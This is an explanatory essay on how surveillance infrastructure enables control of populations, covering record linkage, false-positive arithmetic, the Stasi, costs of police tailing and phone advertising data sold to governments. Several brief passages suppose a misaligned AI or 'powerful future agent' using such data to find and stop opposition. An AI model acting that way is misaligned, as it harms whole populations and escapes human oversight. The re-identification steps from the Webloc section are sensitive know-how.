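# Pervasive surveillance infrastructure and AI-enabled control of populations

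## What control of a population requires

Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of what people do and say, usually to collect information about them and sometimes to deter them from doing something. This is close to the definition in Clarke (1988), written when governments were first linking their computer files. Clarke distinguished personal surveillance, which watches one identified person for a specific reason, from mass surveillance, which watches a large group to find the members who interest the watcher. Mass surveillance was expensive when it needed human watchers. Phones, cameras, licence plate readers and payment cards now record much of the same information as people go about their lives, and AI is making the records cheaper to interpret.

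Writers in law, computer security and AI safety have argued that pervasive surveillance infrastructure would help anyone who sought control over a population, whether a government that turned on its opponents, an intruder who broke into the databases, or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Control here means the ability to find and stop organised opposition across a whole population. It does not require people's loyalty, so a widely hated government can have it.

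### Records that come to describe one person

Surveillance infrastructure is the sensors, identifiers and databases that record what people do, and the links between them, whatever their builders intended. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) use the term more narrowly in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, applying it to the advanced hardware, integrated datasets and biometric models that regimes invest in to watch people. The wider sense is more useful here because much of the equipment belongs to people who acquired it for other purposes. *Surveillance Deputies* (2023), an article in the *Law & Society Review*, is about devices such as doorbell cameras, which householders buy and install themselves and whose data the state regularly seeks.

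An identifier is a value that stays with a person or thing from one record to the next. Examples are phone numbers, licence plates, the advertising ID that a phone supplies to its apps, and the face template, a string of numbers that recognition software computes from a photograph. A location trail is a time-ordered list of the places where one identifier was recorded. Card payments already produced such trails in the 1980s. Each payment recorded the till and the time, and Clarke remarked that surveillance staff who received the record at once could be on their way before the customer left the checkout.

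Record linkage means joining databases that share an identifier to bring together scattered records about the same person.

| Who keeps the record | Identifiers in it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | Phone number ending 417 | In a block of flats on Mill Road all evening |
| Police plate cameras | Licence plate KLM 204 | Enters Station Street at 7:10 pm, leaves at 9:05 pm |
| Bank | Card ending 8831 | Pays a copy shop on Station Street at 8:50 pm |
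| Parking app | Phone number ending 417, plate KLM 204 | An account two years old |
| Pharmacy loyalty scheme | Phone number ending 417, card ending 8831 | An account in the name of A. Novak |

Separately, the first three records describe a person who stayed at home, a car and a customer. The parking app links the phone to the car, and the pharmacy links the phone to the card and supplies a name. Together, the five records describe A. Novak, who apparently left her phone at home, drove to Station Street, stayed for almost two hours and had something copied. A search for every other plate that entered the street at about seven o'clock would give a list of people she may have met. The two linking records are the most ordinary of the five, and nobody kept them to watch anyone. Even if the pharmacy had deleted the names from its file, the phone number would still lead to Novak through the phone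 company's list of subscribers. Recovering a removed name in this way is called re-identification.

People used to count on personal records being impractical to combine. In hearings in 1966 and 1967 on a proposed national data centre in the United States, Representative Frank Horton said that one of the most practical safeguards of privacy was that personal information lay "scattered in little bits and pieces". The government dropped the proposal. Clarke, who quotes Horton, pointed out that a single data bank was no longer necessary, because separate databases on a network would serve just as well if their keepers could reliably tell which records belonged to whom. In 1988 they mostly could not. They had to match people by name, birth date and address, and Clarke cites a New York State programme in which half of the matches were false because of timing problems alone. An Australian agency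 that merged federal files on everyone in Tasmania was satisfied with a hit rate of 70% and never checked how many of the hits were wrong.

Clarke expected that only a bodily attribute, such as a fingerprint, would identify people dependably. Face templates record such an attribute, and a mobile number that someone keeps for ten years and gives to every shop is dependable enough for many purposes. Governments are interested in the data that can be tied to people this way. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) relays reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to analyse data that could include Americans' GPS movements, card payments and search queries.

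### Four tasks

Monitoring a population involves identifying people, locating them, interpreting the records about them, and acting on the result. Sensors and databases do most of the first two tasks. A plate camera logs the plate, place and time, and the vehicle register lists the owner. A phone network logs which mast a phone is using. These records show where a plate or phone was, so they are misleading when someone borrows a car or leaves their phone at home.

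Interpreting location data has required human analysts. Somebody had to decide whether Novak's two hours on Station Street were a political meeting or dinner with her sister, and a person can read only so many location trails in a day. Claims about the falling cost of surveillance can obscure this limit. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) showed that a GPS device cut the cost of following one car by a factor of several hundred, but its figures covered only obtaining the location, not reviewing it or using it in an investigation. A police force that could afford to collect ten million trails in 2014 would still have had too few analysts to read them.

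Language models could ease the shortage of staff to review surveillance records. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will increase how much is recorded, how much of that is processed, and how sophisticated the interpretation is. It reasons that if a model can review phone records at a small fraction of the current cost, it may become worthwhile to look at a hundred times as many. Investigators used to leave most people's records alone partly because reading them wasted salaried time, and that reason weakens as review gets cheaper.

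Acting on the results of surveillance has needed police to make arrests, and courts and guards to deal with the people arrested. Some sanctions, though, need only a database entry. Clarke described what he called cross-system enforcement, in which a person's standing with one organisation depends on their conduct towards another. There had been suggestions in New York City of refusing marriage licences to people with unpaid parking fines, and an Australian identity scheme, later withdrawn, would have suspended a person's right to free medical treatment until they obtained the card.

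Rulers have also depended on analysts and enforcers, who can refuse orders. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity notes that authoritarian regimes needed a large and obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens, and that the KGB, the Soviet security service, purged its own staff to keep them loyal. He suggests that if AI replaced the staff of the American tax authority, its leaders could open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale, with no clerk to leak the list. A model ordered to audit one person, he adds, might have no way of knowing that the choice was political. The state already has police and prisons, so he sees no need for robots in this scenario. He is right about robots for tax audits, but less obviously right for mass arrests, which take as many officers as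 before.

### Why a ruler needs information

A ruler can overpower twenty opponents, but few rulers have enough force to overpower a hundred thousand who act on the same day. Before they can act together, opponents have to find one another, discover that others share their grievance, and agree on a plan. They have to begin while they are still few enough for the police to arrest in one night, so organised opposition is weakest at the start and survives it mainly by going unnoticed.

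The security researcher Schneier makes a similar point about the acceptance of gay relationships in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*. Publicity eventually defeated the prejudice, he writes, but at the beginning people needed privacy to experiment, build a community and organise. His account also implies that secrecy matters less later, because a movement with millions of open supporters gains little from it, and a ruler who first learns of the movement then is too late to stop it. Before that point, both sides can use the same channel. In Syria, Schneier notes in *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, dissidents organised on Facebook while the government used it to identify people to arrest.

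A ruler who does not know who the opponents are can still punish, but only by locking up whole districts or arresting people at random. This gives people who had stayed out of politics a reason to get involved, since staying out no longer protects them. A ruler who can identify the organisers can remove them and leave their neighbours alone. Surveillance can also deter people without any arrests. Clarke observed that people under a camera cannot know when anyone is watching, and some of them will stay away from a meeting for that reason alone.

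Much of the interest in prediction is about timing, because a prediction that worked would let a regime reach organisers during the weeks when they are easiest to stop. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, describe a move from documenting transgressions to anticipating them, and Sania and colleagues write of systems that identify dissenters before they mobilise. Repression is only one of the ways rulers stay in power. Sania and colleagues also draw on research by the political scientists Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, who add co-optation (buying off potential rivals) and legitimation (persuading the public that the regime deserves to rule). A regime that does those two things well has fewer opponents and so needs less information about them.

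### False positives

A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags. When a system searches a whole population for something rare, false positives outnumber the people it flags correctly, even if the system is very accurate. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), police in Arkansas held a young couple with a baby at gunpoint after a plate reader mistakenly marked their car as stolen.

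Suppose that a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 active opponents of the government, and that a test gives the right answer 99% of the time, both about opponents and about everyone else. The test flags 990 of the opponents and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 99,990. The police now have a list of 100,980 names, and about 1% of the people on it are opponents. In general, if a share *p* of the population are opponents and the test is right with probability *a* about anybody, the share of opponents among the people it flags is

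*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)).

With *a* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.0001 this comes to 0.0098.

Accuracy figures from the laboratory can hide how often a classifier would wrongly flag people in a real population. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* mentions a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained to guess sexual orientation from dating photographs. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human guessers, but the researchers had chosen a sample in which half the people were gay. If one in twenty people were gay, and the network were right 80% of the time about both gay and straight people, only about 17% of those it labelled gay would be gay.

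The result also depends on how common opposition is. With 100,000 opponents in the same country instead of 1,000, the 99% test would flag 99,000 of them and 99,000 others, so half the people flagged would be opponents. That share is lowest when opponents are few, which is when a ruler would most like to find them.

This protects people less than the figure of 1% suggests. The list is about a hundredth the size of the population and contains nearly all of the opponents, and about fifty analysts could spend an hour on every name within a year. Further tests would shorten the list quickly if their errors were independent. A second 99% test would leave about 980 opponents and 1,000 others, and a third would leave about 970 opponents and 10 others. But errors in linked records are seldom independent. If a man lives above the copy shop on Station Street, his phone, license plate and bank card records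 will all look suspicious for the same harmless reason.

A ruler who does not mind jailing uninvolved people could skip the extra tests and arrest everyone on the first list. That would require cells and guards for one person in every hundred, and the ruler would have to face their families. Doing less work on the first three tasks would therefore make the fourth much harder.

### Three separate claims

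The argument that surveillance infrastructure helps anyone who seeks control contains three claims. The efficiency claim is that the infrastructure reduces the resources needed for control. The transfer claim is that an actor can use the infrastructure for control even if someone else built it for a different purpose. The necessity claim is that an actor could not gain or keep control without the infrastructure.

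The cost, transfer and necessity claims can each be true without the others. A camera network might save its owner a lot of money but be useless to anyone else, because the owner guards it well and deletes the recordings every night; then only the cost claim holds. A wiretapping function might cost more than it saved the police and still be taken over by a foreign intelligence service; then only the transfer claim holds. If a population could not be controlled without such infrastructure, the necessity claim would hold however expensive the infrastructure was. The claims also need different evidence. Prices bear on the cost claim and recorded takeovers on the transfer claim. A single regime that kept control without such infrastructure is enough to refute the necessity claim as a general rule, though the claim might still be true of a particular kind of actor.

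Civil-liberties lawyers rely mostly on the cost claim and are concerned with government surveillance, especially by police. Their best-known text is Justice Alito's opinion in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device police had attached to a suspect's car for 28 days. Alito wrote that before computers, surveillance for any extended period was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", which protected privacy better than any statute did. Bankston and Soltani turned this into a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and should be subject to the constitutional limits on searches, if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, asks lawmakers to go further and assume that police will abuse any new power to monitor people. On that assumption, a technology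 is acceptable only if legislatures, courts, local communities and individuals with enforceable rights can check its use.

Security researchers tend to make the transfer claim, and they consider a more mixed group of actors: insiders, criminals and foreign states. In *Wiretapping the Internet*, Schneier (2010) objected to an American plan to make communications companies build in access for law enforcement. He wrote that infrastructure suited to surveillance and control invites both, "by the people you expect and the people you don't". He argued that any such system must itself be secured, "and we're not very good at that". He also mentioned analysts at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, who already had access to its systems and used them to spy on their wives and girlfriends.

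Writers on AI safety combine the two claims but disagree about who would control the population. Barez and colleagues mean states, and explicitly include liberal democracies. The OpenAI researcher writing at Windows on Theory means whoever controls the models' training or prompting, which could be a handful of officials. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is AI Safety Dropping the Ball on Privacy* means a "powerful future agent", an AI system that could readily obtain poorly protected personal data and cross-reference it more easily than people can.

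Fewer sources argue outright that surveillance infrastructure is necessary for controlling a population. Windows on Theory comes close by saying that mass surveillance was historically "key for authoritarian governments". So do Sania and colleagues, who cite the political scientist James Scott on states that tried to centralise information as a precondition of administrative control. But both statements are about information, which regimes obtained largely from human informers and paper files for most of the twentieth century. A ruler may therefore need knowledge of the population without needing sensors to collect it.

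## Watching people by hand: the Stasi and the police tail

East Germany is one of the best-documented cases of a state that watched its population mainly through other people. Its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was both a secret police and an intelligence service. The government founded it in February 1950, a few months after the German Democratic Republic (GDR), and enlarged it substantially after strikes and demonstrations across the country surprised the leaders in June 1953. The Stasi's records give some idea of what the four tasks require when people do nearly all the work. The case also bears on the necessity claim, because the ruling Socialist Unity Party held power for forty years without mobile phones, networked cameras or much computing.

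### Staff and informants

Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, puts the Stasi's full-time staff in 1989 at 91,000, for a population of 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one KGB employee for every 595 Soviet citizens in 1990. Some Stasi employees did little surveillance of East Germans, since the ministry also supplied bodyguards, checked passports at the border and took part in the weapons trade.

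The staff depended on a larger number of unofficial informants. Jedlitschka gives 189,000 for 1989. Together with the employees, that was about one in 59 inhabitants. The count is uncertain. Historians had used 174,000 until a study by Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised the figure, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses 142,000 for the 1980s. Most informants worked inside East Germany. The domestic branches ran 173,000 of the 189,000, and the foreign intelligence branch had only 1,550 in West Germany, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online document collection.

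Informants were usually ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Stasi officers chose whom to approach and generally turned away volunteers. Lichter and colleagues note that some people agreed out of conviction and others for benefits such as help at work, and that the Stasi very rarely forced anyone. Informants were supposed to watch for what the Stasi called political underground activity, which could be anything from a private remark to an organised group.

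Informants met officers in secret at regular intervals, and the officers wrote up the meetings. One report, dated 20 June 1989 and reproduced by Stasi-Mediathek, concerns an informant code-named "Zentrum", an archivist who travelled to West Germany for work. The officer recorded plans for the archivist's coming meeting with a director of the West German Federal Archives. The archivist's wife had also visited the West, and she passed on her impression that people there favoured Gorbachev, the Soviet leader.

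The ministry also monitored letters between East Germans and people in the West, as *Access for Private Individuals* describes. That guide comes from the BStU, the agency that managed the Stasi's records after reunification. The ministry tapped telephones too. Surveillance was uneven across the country. Lichter and colleagues report that about a third of the people under constant surveillance lived in the district of Karl-Marx-Stadt, which had 11% of the population. Historians offer several explanations for such differences, including local industry, the strength of the opposition, and the zeal of particular officers.

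### Cards and files

A report was useful only if another officer could find it later. The ministry's main tool for this was F 16, a central card index of persons. According to a BStU study, the cards kept by the foreign intelligence branch recorded surname, birth name, first name, date and place of birth, national identity number, address, occupation, place of work and a registration number. A second index, F 22, listed cases under the same registration numbers. To find what the ministry held on someone, an officer would look up the person's card in F 16, copy the registration number, find the case in F 22 and send for the file. Researchers still search this way, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Sources in the Federal Archives Stasi Records Archive*. Another index, F 77, covered aliases.

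This is record linkage by identifier, done with index cards. It worked well for one task, finding what the ministry had on a named person. Jedlitschka reports that the central card file covered six million people, about one million of them West Germans, and that the surviving card indexes hold some 39 million cards. A person's file could range from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

Searching by place or time was much harder. An officer who wanted the names of everyone who had been on Station Street on a Tuesday evening had no card to look up, because the cards were ordered by person. The answer might have been in the files, spread over reports by a dozen informants, but somebody would have had to read them all to find it. The finding aids inherited from the ministry are mostly about people, as a BStU guide to the holdings remarks, and several service units had their own card files,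 so even a search by name might mean asking in more than one place. The guide also lists some machine-readable data, so the ministry had begun to use computers by the end. But nobody could search for every plate or phone recorded at a given place and time, which is easy in a modern location database, so the Stasi had to start from a suspect.

The files were also hard to move. The archive holds 111 kilometres of them, according to BStU's *About the Archives*. As the regime collapsed in late 1989, Stasi employees tried to shred and burn the evidence, but the smoke revealed what they were doing. Citizens occupied the offices and stopped them, leaving more than 15,500 bags of shredded paper. A 1991 law then let people read what the Stasi had written about them, and let the government check whether applicants for public jobs had been informants. The foreign intelligence cards reached the CIA,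 since the BStU study has a section on changes that the CIA made to them. The transfer claim therefore holds even for paper, although it took a revolution to move most of this archive, and its new owners did not use it to control anyone.

The Stasi preferred quiet methods to open violence when it acted on what it learned. Lichter and colleagues describe how officials refused suspects a place at university, blocked their promotion or had them dismissed, and how relatives got into trouble too. Clarke's cross-system enforcement works in the same way. Jedlitschka also describes what the ministry called *Zersetzung*, secret measures to demoralise people so that they would give up political activity. Officers might spread a distorted story with enough truth in it to make a person's friends suspicious. This took a lot of work, because somebody had to know the target well enough to invent a damaging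 story.

### Effects on trust and income

Lichter and colleagues tried to measure how informants affected the people they lived among. The Stasi may have recruited more informants where people were already distrustful or poor, so simply comparing places with many and few informants would not show their effect. The economists instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These counties had the same laws, because Berlin set almost all policy and districts had no legislative power, and they often had a similar history. But they answered to different Stasi district offices, which decided for themselves how to secure their territory.

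The study compares pairs of such counties. To remove purely local reasons for recruiting informants, it also predicts each county's share of informants from the average share in the district's other counties, and uses only the predicted difference within each pair. The outcomes come from a long-running household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. The economists assigned people to the county where they lived before the Wall fell, even if they later moved.

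The share of informants actively engaged in spying ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% of a county's population, with an average of 0.38%. An increase of one standard deviation, which is 0.14 percentage points or about one more informant for every 700 inhabitants, had these estimated effects after reunification:

- Trust in strangers, which the survey measured in 2003 and 2008, was lower by about a tenth of a standard deviation.
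- People were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say that they intended to vote.
- Monthly income was 84 euros lower, a little over 5%.
- People spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, and were 1.6 points less likely to become self-employed.

The economists checked whether the neighbouring counties differed before the GDR existed. Within the pairs, turnout, unemployment and votes for extreme parties in 1933 showed no relation to later spying, which supports their reading. But the design rests on a small difference. The share of informants differed by 0.149 percentage points on average between neighbouring counties in different districts, and by 0.121 between neighbours in the same district. The number of informants also stands in for all Stasi activity, including arrests and blocked careers, so the results cannot separate the effect of being informed on from that of being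 punished. The figures here are from the 2019 working paper, and Lichter and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021.

If the estimates are about right, watching people through informants cost East Germans much more than the ministry's payroll, and the losses continued twenty years after the Stasi closed. The implications for cameras and phone records are less clear. They do not require anyone to betray a friend, so they might do less damage to trust, but people who know that a machine records all their conversations may withdraw from one another anyway. The study also does not measure whether districts with more informants were better at finding opponents, which is what matters for control.

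### Why the state still fell in 1989

The Stasi knew who its opponents were. On 1 June 1989, five months before the Berlin Wall opened, it completed a report on the opposition, which German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* prints in English. The Stasi counted about 160 groups, nearly all of them under the protection of the Protestant churches. They included 39 ecological groups and 35 peace circles, and had about 2,500 members, of whom about 600 were leaders and about 60 a hard core. The report names members of the hard core, including the painter Bärbel Bohley and the pastor Rainer Eppelmann.

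The ministry had plenty of staff to follow so few people. According to Stasi-Mediathek, Main Department XX, which dealt with the churches, culture and political opposition, had almost 1,500 full-time employees in the autumn of 1989, including its district branches. That is three for every five activists, though the department had other work too. The officers called the groups "manageable and controllable by the state and society", but conceded that efforts to reduce their number had failed because about as many new groups appeared as the authorities dissolved.

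On 9 October thousands of people gathered on Karl Marx Square in Leipzig. No group had organised the gathering, according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, and neither the government nor the army tried to break it up. By then protest was spreading through the country, and hundreds of thousands eventually took part. The Wall opened on 9 November. On 15 January 1990 a crowd occupied the Stasi's headquarters in Berlin.

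Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, offers an explanation of how a government that appears unshakeable can lose its support so quickly. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, because speaking out is dangerous and seems pointless. Kuran, an economist, calls this preference falsification. Everyone sees a public that looks loyal and concludes that the government is popular or at least secure, which gives them a reason to keep pretending. But Kuran told the political scientist Mounk that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it and are worse off for it. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can therefore persuade a few people to stop, which makes the opposition look larger still and persuades others to stop too.

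A numerical example shows why this is so hard to foresee. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, all of whom detest the government. One will protest whatever the others do, a second will join once one other person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. The first worker's protest brings out the second, whose protest brings out the third, until all 100 are protesting. If the second worker in another, otherwise identical factory waits for two others, the first protests alone. Informants who reported every worker's opinion perfectly would send the same report from both factories.

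To tell the factories apart, the secret police would have to know how many others each person needs to see before joining in. People may not know this about themselves, and it changes with the news. In its June report, the Stasi noted that "the current situation in some socialist countries", where communist governments were making concessions, was affecting part of the population. It also left sympathisers out of its figure of 2,500, though it observed that they considerably increased the groups' potential. In Kuran's account, the sympathisers mattered most, and their behaviour depended on one another.

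The Stasi did try to look behind the public show of loyalty. Its informants reported private remarks, and an informant among someone's friends would hear more than a policeman could. But people who know that any friend might be an informant become careful with their friends too, which leaves informants with less to report. A state that could read what people type when they are alone might get closer to their real opinions, but it would still face the difficulty of the two factories.

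*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, an article about the 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, argues that the protests showed the public how bad the regime was, and that its position became untenable once people knew. Kuran instead emphasises what people learn about each other. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the regime falls because the public learns something, regardless of what the police already know.

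Information was still of some use to the regime. The Stasi was partly responsible for the fear that made people hide their opinions, and Jedlitschka thinks that the myth of an all-seeing ministry was central to the party's power. Until 1989, removing organisers early, as described in the previous section, kept opposition groups small. But it could not stop a crowd that had no organisers. To do that, the government needed enough people willing to use force, and in Leipzig it did not try. Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, quotes a Stasi member who said that they had been "more afraid of the people than the people had reason to be" of them.

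The GDR is evidence against the necessity claim, because its ruling party controlled the population for decades without digital sensors or automated analysis. It is weaker evidence against the broadest form of the claim, because the Stasi's card indexes, identity numbers and telephone taps were themselves a surveillance infrastructure. The regime also relied on more than surveillance. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, and the party stopped the loss by building the Berlin Wall and ordering soldiers to shoot at anyone who tried to cross the border illegally.

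### What it costs to follow one person

The Stasi used informants partly because having police officers follow people is so expensive. An informant already works beside the target, whereas an officer has to be paid for every hour spent following a stranger. *United States v. Jones*, the Supreme Court case about the GPS device on a suspect's car, prompted estimates of what such a tail costs.

All nine justices agreed in 2012 that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but for different reasons. Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on officers having physically attached the device to the car. Justice Alito and three others thought the attachment was irrelevant and that four weeks of monitoring violated the driver's reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Sotomayor accepted both arguments. Five justices therefore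 took the view that watching someone's movements on public roads can become a search if it goes on for long enough. In the 1980s the court had ruled that it was not a search to follow a car on public roads with a radio beeper, which helps officers in a nearby car keep track of it.

Alito argued that long surveillance used to be too costly, but he gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani estimated the costs from what the police pay for each additional investigation.

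An hour of an FBI agent's time costs about $50. Average base pay with a location supplement was $78,774 a year. Adding a 25% supplement for long hours and benefits at 33% brings this to about $131,000, which is divided by 2,600 working hours. A car costs about $5 an hour to run, assuming the suspect drives a quarter of the time at 35 miles an hour. Following somebody secretly through a city takes about five cars, one for each direction the suspect might turn and one to move ahead. This costs $275 an hour, with $250 for the agents and $25 for the cars. Over 28 days, or 672 hours, the total is $184,800.

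Tracking a car with a GPS device takes almost no labour. One agent spends an hour fitting it and an hour removing it while a second keeps watch, for a total of four hours of labour, or $200. The monthly service fee is $40, so the total is $240 whether the device stays on the car for a day or for four weeks. To track a phone, the police pay the carrier to report its location. The phone estimates use the prices carriers charged in August 2009, which the American Civil Liberties Union collected through public records requests. The other inputs are mostly from around 2013.

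| Method | What the estimate contains | One person, 28 days | One million people, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | Five agents and five cars, $275 an hour | $184,800 | $184.8 billion |
| Radio beeper and one car | Two agents and one car, $105 an hour, plus $200 to fit and remove the beeper | $70,760 | $70.8 billion |
| Phone, T-Mobile | $100 a day | $2,800 | $2.8 billion |
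| Phone, AT&T | $100 to start and $25 a day | $800 | $800 million |
| GPS device | $200 to fit and remove it, $40 service fee | $240 | $240 million |
| Phone, Sprint | $30 a month | $30 | $30 million |

The last column multiplies the estimates by a million. Bankston and Soltani did not make that calculation.

Over 28 days the five-car tail costs 770 times as much as the GPS device, and over 6,000 times as much as the cheapest phone tracking. The ratio depends heavily on the length of the investigation. Soltani writes in *The Cost of Surveillance*, a post about the article, that GPS tracking is 28 times cheaper than officers. That figure is for a single day, when the device costs $10 an hour because the cost of fitting it is spread over so few hours.

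The estimate for the tail is probably low. It puts one agent in each of the five cars, although the same article assumes two, a driver and a navigator, for pursuit in a single car. With two agents in every car, the cost would be $525 an hour. The FBI reportedly used six to eight agents to replace a GPS device after the *Jones* decision. These corrections widen the difference between the methods.

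Labour matters more than money in physical surveillance. Having five agents follow a suspect around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 50 hours each. At that rate, the Stasi's 91,000 employees could have followed about 5,400 people at a time, or one East German in 3,000, if they had done nothing else. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use when the court decided *Jones*. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following as many people by car would have taken 15,000 agents working around the clock, more than the 13,785 the FBI employed. Allowing for shifts, it would have taken about 50,000.

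### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani's proposed rule compares the cost of a new surveillance technique with the cost of the one before it, using a tenfold reduction as the threshold. A beeper reduced the cost of a 28-day tail by a factor of about 2.6, which is below the threshold and consistent with the Supreme Court's decision that beepers on public roads needed no special protection. GPS tracking then reduced the cost of beeper tracking by a factor of nearly 300. The rule therefore matches the outcomes of the court's main cases, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Bankston and Soltani already knew those cases when they chose the threshold, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

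One advantage of the rule over asking what people expect is that the two sides can produce evidence about costs in court. Orin Kerr, a law professor, had objected that expectations are a poor basis for the law because few people know how often the police use a given technique. An older objection to the rule's approach, from one of the beeper cases, is that constitutional protection should not depend on the police being inefficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome better policing but are concerned about sudden large increases in police power without new legal limits.

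Bankston and Soltani do not discuss what happens when costs fall gradually. If each generation of equipment is five times cheaper than the last, none of them triggers the rule, yet after two generations the cost has fallen by a factor of 25. A court could avoid this problem by always comparing costs with those of officers in cars, and beepers would still fall well short of the threshold. Bankston and Soltani, however, compare GPS tracking with the beeper, the previous generation of technology.

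Mass tracking would always trigger the rule, because the cost per person approaches zero as the number of people tracked grows. Judges had already worried about mass tracking. In 2007 Richard Posner, an appeals court judge, described GPS tracking as a possible alternative to hiring "another 10 million police officers" to follow every vehicle. During the argument in *Jones*, the Chief Justice asked the government's lawyer whether the government could also lawfully put devices on the justices' own cars for a month. The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States*, which concerned records from phone companies.

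### From one suspect to a million people

The last column of the table only illustrates the size of the change, since none of the methods could be extended to a million people at the same unit price.

Tailing a million people would require about 17 million agents, some 1,200 times the number the FBI had, and no government could recruit that many at $50 an hour or any other price. Labor would also limit GPS tracking, though less severely. Fitting and removing a million devices would take four million hours, which would occupy every FBI agent for nearly six weeks. The government would also have to buy the devices. Bankston and Soltani leave out equipment costs on the grounds that the police spread them over many cases.

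The $30 price of locating a phone is low because it leaves out fixed costs that other people have already paid. The customer bought the phone, and the company built its masts to carry calls. The police pay only for looking up the location, and federal law limits the charge to costs that are reasonable and directly incurred. The phone network is an early example of infrastructure that serves a purpose its builders did not have in mind. The $30 price also applies only to Sprint's customers. A million people chosen by a government would be spread over several companies, and at the other two companies' rates, locating that many would cost between $800 million and $2.8 billion. At that scale the government would presumably negotiate, or pass a law to get the records for free.

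The methods also produce different information. A GPS device locates a car to within a few metres but does not identify the driver, and the phone records available at the time were often accurate only to a city block. Agents in cars cost far more, but they can see whom the suspect meets, interpret what they observe, and make an arrest on the spot.

The largest omission is the cost of reading the trails, which could exceed the cost of collecting them. If an analyst costs as much as an FBI agent and spends one hour on each person's four weeks of movements, reading the trails of a million people would cost $50 million, more than Sprint's fee for the data, and occupy about 385 analysts for a year. If the analyst spent one hour on each day of a person's movements, it would cost $1.4 billion, nearly six times as much as the GPS tracking, and occupy almost 11,000 analysts for a year.

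## Phone location data collected for advertising

Police can ask a phone company where a phone has been, or buy its location data from companies that collected it to sell advertising. In February 2020 Byron Tau, a journalist at the *Wall Street Journal*, revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was using data from games and weather apps to track people. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes one such system in detail, based on contracts, release notes and a leaked sales proposal. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced Webloc in 2020, and the American company Penlink now sells it.

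### From an app to a government buyer

Suppose A. Novak, the driver in the earlier example, returns to Station Street one evening and opens a free weather app on her phone. Her coordinates could reach a government agency as follows.

1. The app reads the phone's position. Novak allowed this when she installed it, because she wanted a local forecast.
2. The app has a space for an advertisement. It sends a request to an advertising exchange, a company that auctions such spaces. The request contains the time, the coordinates, the phone's model and language, the name of the app and the phone's advertising ID. It may also contain Novak's age, gender and interests.
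3. The exchange passes the request to dozens or hundreds of firms and invites them to bid. The winner's advertisement appears in less than a second. Every firm that received the request now has Novak's coordinates, whether or not it bid.
4. One of those firms is a data broker, or sells to one. The broker files the coordinates with all its other records for the same advertising ID.
5. A surveillance company buys the broker's records and turns them into a searchable map.
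6. A government agency buys a licence. An analyst outlines Station Street, selects that evening, and finds Novak's phone on the list.

Advertisers call the auction real-time bidding. Citizen Lab reports that it broadcasts an average European's data a few hundred times a day. Surveillance companies can skip steps four and five by bidding in the auctions themselves.

Some location data go straight from apps to brokers without passing through an auction. App makers often build in other companies' software development kits (SDKs) to measure their audience or earn money, and these kits can send a phone's coordinates to a broker. One broker that supplied the US military through another firm claimed to reach 40 million phones through 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps. Penlink told Citizen Lab that it gets its data from SDK providers that obtain users' consent, but Citizen Lab could not establish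 the sources.

The advertising ID links these scattered records into a location trail. The phone's operating system generates the ID and gives the same value to every app that has access, so that an advertiser can tell whether someone who saw an advertisement in a game later bought the product. Without it, a record from Novak's weather app on Station Street and one from a game at her flat would be two unconnected points. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, disputes the advertising industry's long-standing description of the IDs as anonymous, because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers.

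### Putting a name to a trail

Webloc displays advertising IDs, so an analyst who wants the phone owner's name has to work it out. A leaked proposal that a Mexican reseller wrote for El Salvador's police in 2021 calls this vital and explains how to do it. A heat map shows where the phone usually is at night, which is probably the owner's home, and during the day, which is probably their workplace. The names of nearby Wi-Fi networks may reveal a surname, and the proposal also suggests sending officers to the address.

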